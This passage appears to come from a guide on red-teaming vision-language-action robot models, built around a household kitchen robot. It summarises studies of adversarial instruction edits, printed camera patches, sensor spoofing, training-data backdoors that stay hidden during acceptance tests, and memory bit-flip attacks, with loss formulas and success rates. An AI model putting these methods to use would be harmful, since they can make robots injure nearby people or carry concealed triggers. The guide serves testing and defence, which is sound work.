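A chat model refuses in words, and its developers trained it on examples in which refusing was the right answer. Converting it into a VLA model changes both its output and its training examples. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at every step, so it can refuse only by holding still. The further training uses recordings of robots completing tasks. Unless some recordings show a robot declining a task, they don't teach the model to hold still when a request is harmful. The training may also weaken the model's earlier tendency to refuse, because it adjusts the weights that encode that tendency.

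That argument is based on how the models are built, so it needs checking for each product. The finding by Zhang and colleagues makes it plausible, since refusals failed to cover commands even in planners that nobody had retrained. The check takes little effort. A tester requests a plainly harmful task with familiar objects, without disguising it, and sees whether the arm starts to move. Some robots use a chat model above the VLA model to interpret requests, and the chat model may well refuse. An intruder who can write directly to the VLA model's instruction input would bypass it.

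### Text that steers the movements

OpenVLA outputs its movements as tokens, so a method for making a language model output a chosen word can also make the robot output a chosen movement. Jones, Robey and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025) with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box method from chatbot research. It uses gradients to find which token in the prompt most affects the output, tries replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting text can look like gibberish. According to *When Alignment Fails*, they later prepared such text on one model and transferred it to others, so an attacker doesn't need the target model's weights. *When Alignment Fails* also reports that a fine-tuned OpenVLA failed 79% of tasks in simulation when attacked with the basic method.

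*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jones and colleagues could make OpenVLA perform chosen low-level actions and sustain them over many steps. The later study argues that this does not give an attacker control over what the robot accomplishes. To put a bowl on the wrong surface, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release in the right order, and a constant push to the left does not produce that sequence.

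Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore searched for text that redirects the whole task. Their attacker can change only the written instruction, not the camera images, the scene or the model, and must do so before the robot starts. The altered instruction must still read as the original command and may not mention the attacker's goal or contain an override or correction. In practice, it is usually the original command with a few characters changed.

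The search uses the victim model as its own guide. For any camera image, the researchers query the model with the original instruction, with a plain statement of the attacker's goal, and with the candidate text. They measure how far the candidate's actions are from the goal's actions (d_t) and from the original's (d_b), and divide both by the distance between those two. The main part of the candidate's score is

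loss = max(0, d_t − d_b + μ),

where μ is a safety margin. With μ = 0.1, a candidate at d_t = 0.2 and d_b = 0.9 has a loss of zero, because it already behaves much more like the attacker's goal. At d_t = 0.9 and d_b = 0.2 the loss is 0.8.

Stored images are again not enough, so the search runs the robot with the best candidates, adds the resulting images to the collection, and repeats the scoring. This requires many queries and a chance to practise on the same model in the same setting, but not access to the model's weights.

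An attack counted as successful only if the object ended up where the attacker wanted it and the original task failed. Across nine VLA models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the attack succeeded in 82.8% (VLA-0) to 97.5% (π0.5) of eligible cases, meaning those in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. The typical successful edit changed between two and six characters. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in only 69.4% of cases, so the attack's 91.8% success rate against it corresponds to at most about 64% of all the cases considered. A less capable robot is harder to redirect, so improving it may also make it easier to attack.

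The researchers also tested the attacks on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned three of the models, π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1, for a small SO-100 arm and searched for attack text on the arm itself, with an operator ready to stop it. They ran 20 tabletop tasks with 15 trials per condition, moving the objects by up to about 3 centimetres between trials. They report that success at the original tasks fell sharply and that the redirection worked. The simulated attacks were tailored to one exact starting arrangement, so these trials are better evidence that the attack text still works when the scene changes slightly.

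In π0.5, the effect came from the misspelled word for the destination. When the researchers restored the model's internal values for that word to what the correct spelling produces, the pull towards the attacker's goal disappeared. This suggests correcting the text before the model receives it. They tested this against an attacker who knew of the defence and searched again. Spelling correction reduced the attacker's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing every instruction with the nearest entry on a list of approved commands reduced it to 7.4%, and the robot kept 94.2% of its normal performance. However, using a fixed list gives up the open-ended language that made the robot attractive. A request to put a mug next to a plate may be replaced with a command to put it on the plate.

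In the kitchen, the teenager has little use for this attack, since someone who can type the instruction can ask the robot to put the bowl somewhere else. The attack would also be hard to deliver by voice, because speech recognition normally produces correctly spelled words. The remote intruder has more to gain and could change a few characters as the instruction passes from the speech recogniser to the model. The robot could then leave a towel on the hob instead of the worktop, and anyone checking the log would see what looks like a typing error.

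### Text placed in the scene

A visitor with no access to the model can also attack it by placing printed text where the robot's camera will see it. Developers build VLA models from vision-language models, which can often read printed text, and OpenVLA processes the image and the instruction together. Nothing in that design marks the user's sentence as an instruction and the words on a poster as part of the scene.

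Gong and colleagues' review, discussed earlier, includes misleading signs that redirected language-controlled robots. It is less certain that signs would redirect a VLA model, because training on robot recordings may leave it less able to read text or less likely to act on it. A tester can check whether the robot is responding to the words by showing it the same sign with the message, with the letters scrambled, and blank. If the scrambled sign disturbs the arm as much as the readable one, the cause is visual and the attack belongs with the camera attacks, as do attacks that alter text and image together.

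### Ordinary instructions that make a policy fail

Some instructions are dangerous even though no attacker wrote them. Embodied red teaming is an automated, black-box search for these. A language model receives a picture of the scene and a task that the robot can do, and proposes different ways a user might phrase the task. The robot attempts each version, usually in simulation, and the failures guide the next proposals. A filter for malicious requests would let all of these wordings through.

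*When Alignment Fails* gives some idea of how much wording can matter, although it used gradients to choose the words. When it replaced the names of objects with vague expressions such as "the item", the fine-tuned OpenVLA failed in 74% of tasks. Using vaguer spatial words, such as "near" instead of "between", led to failure in about 40%. For comparison, Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that an OpenVLA fine-tuned for the same benchmark fails in 23.5% of tasks with the normal wording. Some of the increase comes from ambiguity in the instructions, because a person told to pick up "the item" from a full table would not know which one was meant either. The search should therefore keep only wordings that a person in the room would carry out correctly, and count any hazardous outcome from those as a failure of the policy. Safety limits outside the policy should handle harmless wording in a dangerous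 scene.

### Cases to include in a test

For every case below, the tester should enter the kitchen robot's reply and its commands separately in the record described earlier. The teenager's 200 instructions are enough for the persuasion search but not for the search for altered characters, which is a test for an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model.

| Case | Comparison | What to look for |
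|---|---|---|
| A plainly harmful request, spoken and typed | A harmless request with the same objects | Whether the arm moves, whatever the robot replies |
| A refused request repeated without its context | The same words in a new conversation | Whether the refusal lasts beyond one sentence |
| An automated persuasion search | Direct requests | Any hazardous outcome within the budget |
| An instruction to change or disable a protective function | The same function before the instruction | Whether the speed limit, scanner and emergency stop still work |
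| A few altered characters in a valid command | The correct spelling, with objects in several positions | Where each object ends up |
| Printed words in view of the camera | The same sign scrambled, and blank | Whether the arm follows the message |
| Ordinary rewordings of routine tasks | The wording used in training | Hazardous outcomes, counted apart from unfinished tasks |

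## Attacks through cameras and other sensors

If the kitchen robot refuses a visitor's harmful instruction, the visitor can instead leave a printed pattern where the robot's camera will see it. A remote intruder can add the same pattern to the images sent to the server. Most research on such patterns builds on the patch that Wang and colleagues made for OpenVLA in 2024. They needed the model's full weights to make it, and later researchers have tried to make patches without them. Unlike the ANNIE experiments, the studies in this section count unfinished tasks, not hazardous outcomes.

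### Three goals for a patch

Wang and colleagues optimised patches for three goals. One of them, the far-end objective (formula in the first section), pushes chosen movement numbers as far as possible from their correct values, because shifting a number to the neighbouring bin hardly changes the hand's movement.

The direction objective turns the hand away from its path. If p is the correct change in position and p_adv is the model's output with the patch in view, the attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

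L = α · cos(p_adv, p) + β / ‖p_adv − p‖.

The cosine is 1 when both movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second term shrinks as the distance between the movements grows, and α and β weight the two terms. If the correct movement is 1 centimetre to the right, an output of 1 centimetre to the left gives a cosine of −1 and a distance of 2 centimetres, so the attack does well on both terms.

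With the chosen-action objective, the attacker picks a target bin t for a movement number and tries to force the model to output it by minimising −log P(t), where P(t) is the probability the model gives that bin. The loss falls from about 4.6 when the probability is 1% to about 0.1 when it is 90%. In principle, this lets an attacker dictate each movement. Wang and colleagues always chose zero as the target, so their results show that a patch can hold an arm back, but they don't show that it can steer the arm to a chosen place.

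### What the patches did to OpenVLA

The researchers tested four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one group of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They made a patch on one version and used it on all four. A patch of random noise raised the failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. When applied to the three position numbers, the far-end objective made every run fail, and the direction objective made 89.7% fail. The chosen-action objective also made every run fail when it forced all three position numbers to zero. Forcing one of the rotations to zero made only 67.6% of runs fail, probably because many of the tasks do not need that rotation.

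An ordinary attack, which only tries to make the model choose a wrong bin, did almost as well as the best specialised objective. This is consistent with the argument about small steps, because the wrong bins were usually well beyond the neighbouring one. The far-end objective had a clearer advantage when the researchers made the patch on the original OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and then tested it on the simulated versions. It caused 97% to 100% of runs to fail, while the ordinary attack caused 56% to 80% to fail in two of the task groups.

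The evidence from a physical robot is more limited. The success rate of just over 43% comes from 100 trials of the far-end patch on a UR10e arm with one fixed camera. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the arm failed without the patch, so the share of failures caused by the patch is unknown. They saw erratic movements during successful attacks, which would matter more to a person beside the arm than the unfinished task.

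### Attacking the image encoder alone

The far-end patch needs gradients through the whole model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack, which needs gradients only through the image and text encoders. It does not require access to the language model that chooses the action, or any knowledge of the robot.

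The attack has two parts. One disturbs the match between the picture and the instruction. If p_i describes the i-th region of the clean picture, p′_i describes the same region with the patch present, and w_j describes the j-th word, the attacker maximises the average over all regions and words of

| cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) |.

If the patch lowers the similarity between the region with the bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.8 to 0.3, that pair contributes 0.5 to the first part. The other part makes each region's description with the patch as unlike its clean description as possible, compared with the descriptions of other regions. It has four times the weight of the first, partly because some VLA models make little use of the match between words and pictures.

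With a patch covering about 5% of the picture, OpenVLA failed every simulated run. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, failed 65% of runs on average, up from 3% without a patch, and π0 failed 46%, up from 15%. The last two models also use a wrist camera. Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch because they could not calculate how a single patch would look from both cameras at once. Their attack therefore resembles tampering with two video streams more than placing one printed patch in the robot's view.

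Random noise had a larger effect here than in the 2024 experiments. It raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 47%, more than a quarter of the increase that the optimised patch produced. Testers should therefore always include a meaningless pattern of the same size and in the same position as the optimised patch. If it disturbs the robot nearly as much, the policy has a robustness problem that everyday patterns, such as a patterned tablecloth, might also expose.

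### Patches that transfer to unseen models

The patches in both studies came to look like parts of a robot arm, although nobody had set that as a goal. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a VLA model's need to find its own arm in the picture before it can work out how to reach an object. If the model mistakes a patch for the arm, it plans every movement from the wrong starting point. Models with very different outputs share this need, so a patch that imitates an arm should work on many of them.

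Their method creates this resemblance deliberately. It first weakens the real arm's features by making the encoder's description of the picture as different as possible from the clean one, especially in the regions that receive most attention. It also pulls the description of the patch towards that of an arm. The target for the patch alternates every five steps between words such as "claw" or "end-effector" and the encoder's average description of the real arm. When Fu and colleagues did not weaken the real arm's features, most of the effect on other models disappeared.

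A patch made on one version of OpenVLA caused an average of 61.6% of runs to fail when tested on 11 other models in simulation, compared with 37.5% for the best earlier attack. Results differed widely between model families. The other three versions of OpenVLA failed almost every run. Four versions of UniVLA, which represents actions differently, failed 74% of runs on average, up from 5%. Four versions of CronusVLA failed only 21%, up from 8%. CronusVLA uses several successive images, which might help it, but the experiments did not isolate the reason.

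One experiment closely matches the situation of the kitchen visitor, who has the public weights but not the fine-tuned ones. Fu and colleagues used the original OpenVLA and real-world recordings to make a patch that caused all four fine-tuned versions to fail at least 99% of simulated runs.

A cruder attack, which needs no access to the model's weights, pastes an ordinary image of a robot arm into the camera picture. It raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16% to 66% but had much less effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA. Printing such an image takes so little effort that a tester should try it before computing an attack.

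These experiments also conflict with the earlier results. Wang and colleagues had reported failure rates of 97% to 100% for far-end patches made on real recordings. When Fu and colleagues repeated that attack, the same kinds of OpenVLA model failed in 27% to 51% of runs, not far above their normal failure rates of 16% to 45%. Differences in where the patch sat or how long the researchers optimised it may explain the gap. If a published attack works poorly in one test, the robot may still be vulnerable to it, because another implementation may work far better. Fu and colleagues also cite *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) as another attempt at transferable patches, and report that its patches also came to resemble robot arms.

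### An attacker who sees only the start of a task

Optimising a patch on complete recordings assumes that the attacker knows how the whole task will unfold. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 pictures of a run. At OpenVLA's usual speed of about six steps per second, 30 pictures take about five seconds. The attacker can place one fixed patch but still needs internal information from the model, including its attention values, which show what parts of the picture each word draws on.

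The method places the patch where the attention is strongest. It then optimises the pattern to move the attention for the instruction's nouns away from the right objects, and to bend the hand's path. The bend is measurable as curvature,

κ = ‖r′ × r″‖ / ‖r′‖³,

where r is the hand's position over time and the dashes mark its first and second derivatives. On a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres, κ is 10 per metre, and a tighter turn gives a higher value. The method tries 100 possible directions for the next movements, keeps the one that would add most curvature, and optimises the patch to push the model's output that way.

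With 30 pictures, the patches caused OpenVLA to fail 81% of simulated runs, compared with 59% for the far-end objective from 2024 using the same pictures. With ten pictures, the new method's rate fell to 59%. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At six steps per second, most of the benchmark's tasks would be over by then, so the attack is realistic mainly against a robot that repeats a task, such as one that unloads a dishwasher every evening.

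Some of the clearest hardware results come from Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, who ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm with an overhead camera and mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, facing the camera. The robot attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. Because they measured the normal success rate, we can attribute most of these failures to the object they added. Testing a blank board of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the printed pattern.

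### A patterned ball

A flat patch works best when it faces the camera, which is hard to ensure when the camera is on a moving wrist. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead wrapped a pattern around a ball with a 3-centimetre radius. They tested this ball, which they call the Universal Adversarial Object, on π0 and RDT, two policies that control a pair of arms using three cameras.

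They needed only the models' outputs, with no weights or gradients. The pattern P consists of about 49,000 colour values. Testing each value separately would take far too many runs, so the method nudges all of them up or down at random and compares two runs:

g ≈ [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c · Δ.

Here Δ is the random list of +1s and −1s, c is the size of the nudge, and L is lower when the attack works better. g is a rough estimate of how each value affects L, and the method then changes the pattern in the direction that lowers L. The score gives most weight to task failure, but also rewards departures from the normal path and abrupt changes of direction.

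This black-box attack takes many attempts. The researchers used 500 rounds for each combination of model and task, with two models and 13 tasks, all in simulation. No household visitor could make that many attempts on the kitchen robot itself. An attacker would need a copy of the policy and a simulator that resembles the kitchen, and could then bring the finished ball on a single visit.

The reported reductions of 31.2% to 39.9% in success are percentage points, the normal success rate minus the rate under attack. In tidy scenes, π0's average success rate fell from about 77% to 37%, and RDT's from about 60% to 27%. In cluttered scenes with odd lighting, both models' rates fell from roughly 33% to about 2%. The drop in points is slightly smaller in the cluttered scenes, even though both models almost always fail there under attack. A report should therefore give both success rates as well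 as the difference.

Success fell by 14 to 19 points even when only one camera could see the ball. The ball reduced success more when it appeared in the wrist cameras' view than in the overhead camera's, probably because the policies rely on the wrist view for grasping. Larger balls were less effective, since they often extended beyond the edge of the picture.

On a physical Aloha robot with two arms, adding the patterned ball, which could pass for a toy, reduced average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the trials with a plain ball, so some of the failures may come from having any unexpected object on the table, especially in cluttered scenes where the policies already struggled. The term "universal" may also be too broad, because the researchers apparently optimised the pattern on the same models and tasks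 they tested.

### When the arm stops moving

An attacker may prefer a robot that does nothing. The chosen-action patches come closest to this because they are designed to produce zero movement, and Wang and colleagues saw the arm's range shrink along the attacked axis. A patch made on real recordings and aimed at all three position values caused 86.6% of simulated tasks to fail. That rate does not show how many arms stood still, because an arm that moved off course would also count as a failure.

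A robot that stops partway through a task can still be dangerous. The kitchen robot might hold a towel over a lit hob or keep a person's hand pinned against the worktop. The speed limit would not help, because a motionless arm is within it, and an emergency stop might not free the person's hand if the joints lock when the power goes off. A tester looking for this attack should record how long the arm stays still while the task is unfinished, what the gripper holds, and whether the robot releases a trapped dummy hand.

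### Altering the picture and the instruction together

A remote intruder can alter both of the model's inputs, the picture and the instruction. *When Alignment Fails*, which also tested the altered wordings described in the previous section, searches for a picture and an instruction that no longer match. It measures the mismatch as the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack does, except that the words change too, so w′_j replaces w_j in the second cosine.

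These joint attacks caused the fine-tuned OpenVLA to fail in 96% to 100% of simulated runs on average. Combining the channels probably did not make the attack much stronger. A patch on the robot's arm alone caused every run to fail, so changing the text as well could not raise the failure rate. A patch elsewhere in the scene caused an average of 75% of runs to fail, and the basic text attack in the previous section caused 79% to fail, so the joint attack may have an advantage over weaker attacks of each kind.

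The study's black-box image attacks used ordinary noise. Runs failed 85% of the time with scattered black and white pixels and 48% of the time with smoother Gaussian noise. All of these figures call for caution because the results table gives no failure rate without an attack and each task had only five trials. The researchers also stopped each run after 200 steps, whereas Xiaofei Wang and colleagues allowed 220 to 520 in the same benchmark. Some of the longer tasks may have run out of time even without an attack.

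### Comparing the results

The table gives the share of tasks that failed, the only outcome all six studies report in some form. Several entries are averages over groups of tasks.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Policy and setting | Failed without attack | Failed with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | All weights | OpenVLA, simulation | 23.5% | Up to 100% |
| | | UR10e arm | Not reported | Just over 43% |
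| Xu and colleagues | Encoder weights | OpenVLA, simulation | 25% | 100% |
| | | π0, simulation | 15% | 46% |
| Fu and colleagues | Weights of another model | UniVLA, simulation | 5% | 74% |
| | | CronusVLA, simulation | 8% | 21% |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | Internal information and the start of a run | OpenVLA, industrial arm, two tasks | 28% and 42% | 88% and 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs from thousands of simulated runs | π0, two-armed robot | 40% | 72% |
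| | | RDT, two-armed robot | 57% | 82% |
| *When Alignment Fails* | Weights, and control of picture and text | OpenVLA, simulation | Not reported | 96–100% |

The attacks can't be ranked from these rows, because the models, tasks and patch positions all differ. OpenVLA looks especially weak, but it is the oldest of these models and the one that researchers have attacked most. The hardware results deserve more weight than the simulated ones, although they come from a few laboratory tasks. For the kitchen robot, a tester would use the same patterns but count how often the five hazardous outcomes occur.

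### Defences that clean or harden the picture

The simplest defence alters each picture before the policy receives it, to try to destroy the pattern. Wang and colleagues tried four existing techniques in 2024, and the patches got past most of them. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and a slight blur. The average failure rate fell from 81% to 79% with compression and to 80% with blur. These results are enough to rule out such defences as the main protection. Neither group says that it redesigned its patches to beat them, so an attacker who prepared for them would probably do at least as well.

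Xu and colleagues retrained the image encoder instead. If E is the new encoder, E₀ the original, v a clean picture and v′ the same picture with a patch, they minimised

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first half keeps the encoder's description of clean pictures unchanged, so the rest of the model does not need retraining. The second half trains the encoder to describe a patched picture the same way as the clean one. The patches kept changing during training so that the encoder would not learn to ignore just one.

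With the new encoder, OpenVLA's average failure rate fell from 100% to 66% under the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack, from 97% to 78% under the far-end objective, and from 97% to 61% under the direction objective. The failure rate without an attack rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. The encoder is a real improvement, but a robot that fails two tasks in three in front of a printed sheet is still easy to disrupt. On the longest tasks, at least 87% of attacked runs still failed.

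It is unclear from the main text whether the researchers made new patches against the finished encoder. An attacker who obtained its weights could make them, and the failure rate might rise again. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested their spelling correction in this harder way, but none of the image defences here has clearly passed such a test. A tester should install the defence first and then use the whole attack budget to search for patterns that defeat it.

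Wang and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to work out from the arm's physical structure where its joints can be and reject visual evidence that contradicts this. The idea is promising if *VLA-Hijack* is right about how patches work. Robots normally have joint sensors, so software could compare the arm's measured position with where the model seems to locate it in the camera image. Nobody in these studies built such a check, and it would be only as reliable as the joint sensors.

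### Sensors other than cameras

Many policies also take the robot's own state as input. Yang and colleagues list joint angles and hand positions among the inputs of a VLA model, but they ruled out changing them. None of the other studies in the table attacked a joint, depth or inertial sensor. *Phantom Menace* (2025), which Fu and colleagues cite, addresses physical attacks on the sensors of VLA models. Testers cannot use the failure rates for printed patches to estimate failure rates for attacks on these other sensors.

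The work should start with a list of the sensors that the policy really uses, since an attack on a depth camera cannot mislead a model that receives only colour pictures. For each one, the tester can ask what a false reading would do:

- **Joint sensors.** If the shoulder sensor is wrong by 3 degrees and the arm is 60 centimetres long, the hand is about 3 centimetres from where the robot calculates it to be. That could be the width of the gap between a knife and a finger.
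- **Depth sensors.** If a cup appears farther away than it is, the hand may reach it at full speed and knock it over.
- **Inertial sensors.** These measure acceleration and rotation. A wheeled robot that uses them for balance or navigation could correct for a tilt that does not exist.
- **Microphones.** When software turns speech into text before the model receives it, a hidden loudspeaker can deliver any of the spoken attacks from the previous section. The tester should play them at different volumes and distances, and check whether the robot accepts a voice from a television.

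The easiest way to begin is to alter the sensor readings in software by adding an offset, delaying the signal, or repeating an old value. This shows which errors would be dangerous if an attacker could cause them. Testing whether anyone can cause them from outside the robot requires trials with light, sound, magnets or whatever else affects the sensor. The tester should report the two results separately. If a false joint reading makes the robot respond dangerously, an intruder who can change data inside the robot could exploit that directly, but a visitor could do so only if some physical means can produce the same reading.

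## Attacks on the model, its training data and the robot's software

Someone who gains access to the kitchen robot's software can alter the model, the recordings it learns from, or the programs that carry out its commands, as well as the sensor readings. The printed patches in the previous section mislead a model that nobody has tampered with, and a tester can look for them by trying inputs until one makes the robot misbehave. Tampering is harder to detect, because an attacker who controls part of the training can make the model behave well in every situation a tester is likely to try.

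### How a backdoor passes an acceptance test

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a coloured mug or an unusual word. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the training objective as

L = E_clean[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ · E_poison[ℓ(f(x′), y*)].

Here x is an ordinary input and y is the correct action, while x′ is an input that contains the trigger and y* is the action the attacker wants. The function ℓ measures the model's error, and λ sets how much weight the triggered inputs get in training. A model that learns both responses acts correctly in ordinary scenes and takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

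An acceptance test without the trigger measures only the first half of that formula. The kitchen robot could complete 950 of 1,000 trial tasks with either a clean model or a backdoored one if no trial included the trigger. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this phase dormancy and describes a later phase, reinforcement, in which the robot stores the outcome of an attack as legitimate experience. A maker that retrains its robots on their own recordings could then teach them the bad behaviour again without further action by the attacker.

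### From general failure to a chosen movement

*BadVLA* considers a firm that trains models for other companies and tampers with one of them. In the first stage of the attack described in *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker retrains the part of the model that processes pictures, minimising

L = mean ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α · mean ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The first term keeps the model's internal description of ordinary scenes close to that of an untouched copy, f_ref. The second term, weighted by α, pushes the descriptions with and without the trigger apart. The cosine similarity between these two descriptions fell from 0.98 to 0.21. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the part of the model that produces the descriptions and trains the rest on clean recordings. This training doesn't include the kind of description that the trigger produces, so when the trigger appears, the arm begins normally and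 gradually goes off course.

The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The study scores the attack by combining its effect with its concealment:

ASR = (1 − triggered success / clean model's triggered success) × (normal success / clean model's normal success).

In the pixel-block test on the group of longest tasks, a clean model completed 96.7% of runs. The backdoored model completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it, which gives a score of 1 × 95.0 / 96.7, or 98.2%. The score counts failed tasks and does not measure hazardous outcomes.

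Other backdoors make the robot do something specific. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors while a robot is working, shows three on a simulated task of putting two groceries in a basket. BadVLA made the arm move away from the groceries. GoBA, a goal-oriented backdoor triggered by physical objects, made it pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead. DropVLA made the gripper open in the middle of the task. An earlier attack, TabVLA, also forces the gripper open.

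The kitchen robot carries hot tea, so making its gripper open is the most direct way to create a hazard. GoBA may be the hardest attack to notice, because the arm moves competently throughout and only the choice of object is wrong.

### Small errors between pictures

A sudden release or swerve might trip software that checks a robot's motion for jolts, and it might stand out to someone reviewing the training recordings. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, instead add a small error to each movement while the robot executes an action chunk without looking at new pictures. If δ_i is the error at step i of a chunk of K steps, the hand ends up displaced by

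E = δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_(K−1).

An error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 5 centimetres over 50 steps. Many robots take a new picture sooner than that. The robot arms used by Black and colleagues executed 16 actions before the next picture, which would limit the displacement to 1.6 centimetres per chunk of actions, although the total would keep growing if the trigger stayed in view.

The size of the error follows the curve S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³, where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the attack. The curve starts with zero slope and zero curvature, so the error begins smoothly. The attacker needs no access to the model and only has to add altered recordings to the training data, one per task or about 2% of the total. In these recordings, a small red dot appears when the hand comes within 15 centimetres of the object, and the drift starts then. The robot narrowly misses the object, which looks like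 an ordinary mistake.

Bingxin Xu and colleagues found that the attack became much more successful when the chunk grew from one step to four, and that longer chunks added less. Frequent replanning should therefore weaken the attack, but it requires more computation. A constant error worked about as well as the smooth one, so the smoothness only helps hide the attack. The main experiments do not test the attack against a working motion filter, and the claim that it would evade one rests mostly on mathematics.

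### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Researchers disagree about whether the kitchen robot maker's fine-tuning would erase a backdoor in the public weights it started from. *BadVLA* reports average attack success of 91% to 98% after further training on other groups of tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested the same attack on OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and measured 31.7%. They say BadVLA relies on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. That might explain the gap, because BadVLA hides the backdoor in a part of the model that its own second training stage leaves frozen, and a user might retrain that part.

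The researchers then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The image encoder, the language model and the connection between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the action and read the robot's own state. They trained the backdoor into only the stable parts, using demonstrations with a blue mug in the scene, and then fine-tuned the whole model on clean data, as a customer would.

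Average attack success on OpenVLA after this fine-tuning was 95.3%. Spreading the backdoor over the whole model gave 42.2%, and putting it in the parts that change most gave 10.8%. Heavy JPEG compression of the pictures reduced the 95.3% success rate only to 87.5%, probably because a mug remains recognisable in a poor picture. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules reduced it from 95.3% to 90.4%.

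The table gives the share of tasks that the backdoored robots completed, averaged over groups of tasks. The last column gives each study's own score.

| Study | Trigger | Policy and setting | Completed without trigger | Completed with trigger | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Pixel block, red mug or red stick | OpenVLA, simulation | 96% | 1% | 91.5–100% |
| Bingxin Xu and colleagues | Red dot | VLA-Adapter, simulation | 95% | About 6% | 93.2% |
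| | | π0, simulation | 92% | About 7% | 92.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Blue mug | OpenVLA after fine-tuning, simulation | 95% | 3% | 95.3% |
| | | π0.5 after fine-tuning, simulation | 91% | 8% | 85.9% |
| | | OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning, Franka arm | 28% | 5% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% score in the last row comes from a physical arm that already failed 72% of its tasks without the mug, while a clean model failed 71%. The robot was performing poorly before the mug appeared, and the mug made it worse. The test shows that a real object in front of a real camera can trigger the backdoor, but the simulated results are stronger evidence that a capable robot can contain a hidden one.

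### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran attacks from several studies on the same three models and the same simulated tasks. They also built their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with the word "magic" in the instruction. The table shows average success rates for some of the attacks.

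| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, far-end objective | 100% | 39% | Not applicable |
| Patch, chosen-action objective | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Altered text, from Jones and colleagues | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| BadVLA, physical object as trigger | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| TabVLA, object and text as trigger | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| BackdoorVLA | 75% | 52% | 48% |

The patches and the altered text lose most of their effect on the two newer models, while BadVLA and TabVLA work almost equally well on all three. This is probably because an attacker who controls the training can create a weakness instead of having to find an existing one through the input. A maker that chose a model because it resists patches would therefore gain little protection against a dishonest supplier.

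BackdoorVLA's lower success rates reflect a harder goal. A patch or BadVLA attack counts as successful whenever the task fails, even if the robot would have failed anyway, but BackdoorVLA succeeds only if the robot performs the attacker's sequence, such as throwing a piece of fried chicken in the bin. Its success rate ranged from 100% on one group of tasks with OpenVLA to 19% on the group with the longest tasks. On a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, it reached 50%, with a blue cube as the object.

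An attacker who can contribute recordings to the training data can plant a backdoor without controlling the training process. Jiayu Li and colleagues obtained working backdoors by poisoning 4% of the data, and Bingxin Xu and colleagues did so with about 2%. *BadVLA* had given the impression that this would not work, because simply mixing triggered examples into its training data left the model unable to do any task.

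### Changing the weights in memory

A model's weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and changing one bit can change a number drastically. Many robots store weights as eight-bit integers to save space. In the usual format, the number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. An attack called Rowhammer flips bits by accessing neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a study of bit flips in language models, describes an earlier attack that altered weights in an Nvidia graphics card's memory and caused false alarms in traffic monitoring. The attacker has to run a program on the machine that holds the model, so the tester should find out who else can run programs on the kitchen robot's rented server.

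The number of bit flips an attacker needs depends on how the model produces its actions. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four model variants, using gradients to choose the bits. One to five flips reduced task success to zero in policies that output tokens, as OpenVLA does, or that calculate the movement directly. Flow-matching policies such as π0 needed about 100 to 300. Hundreds of random flips did no harm, so a test with random memory errors would miss the problem.

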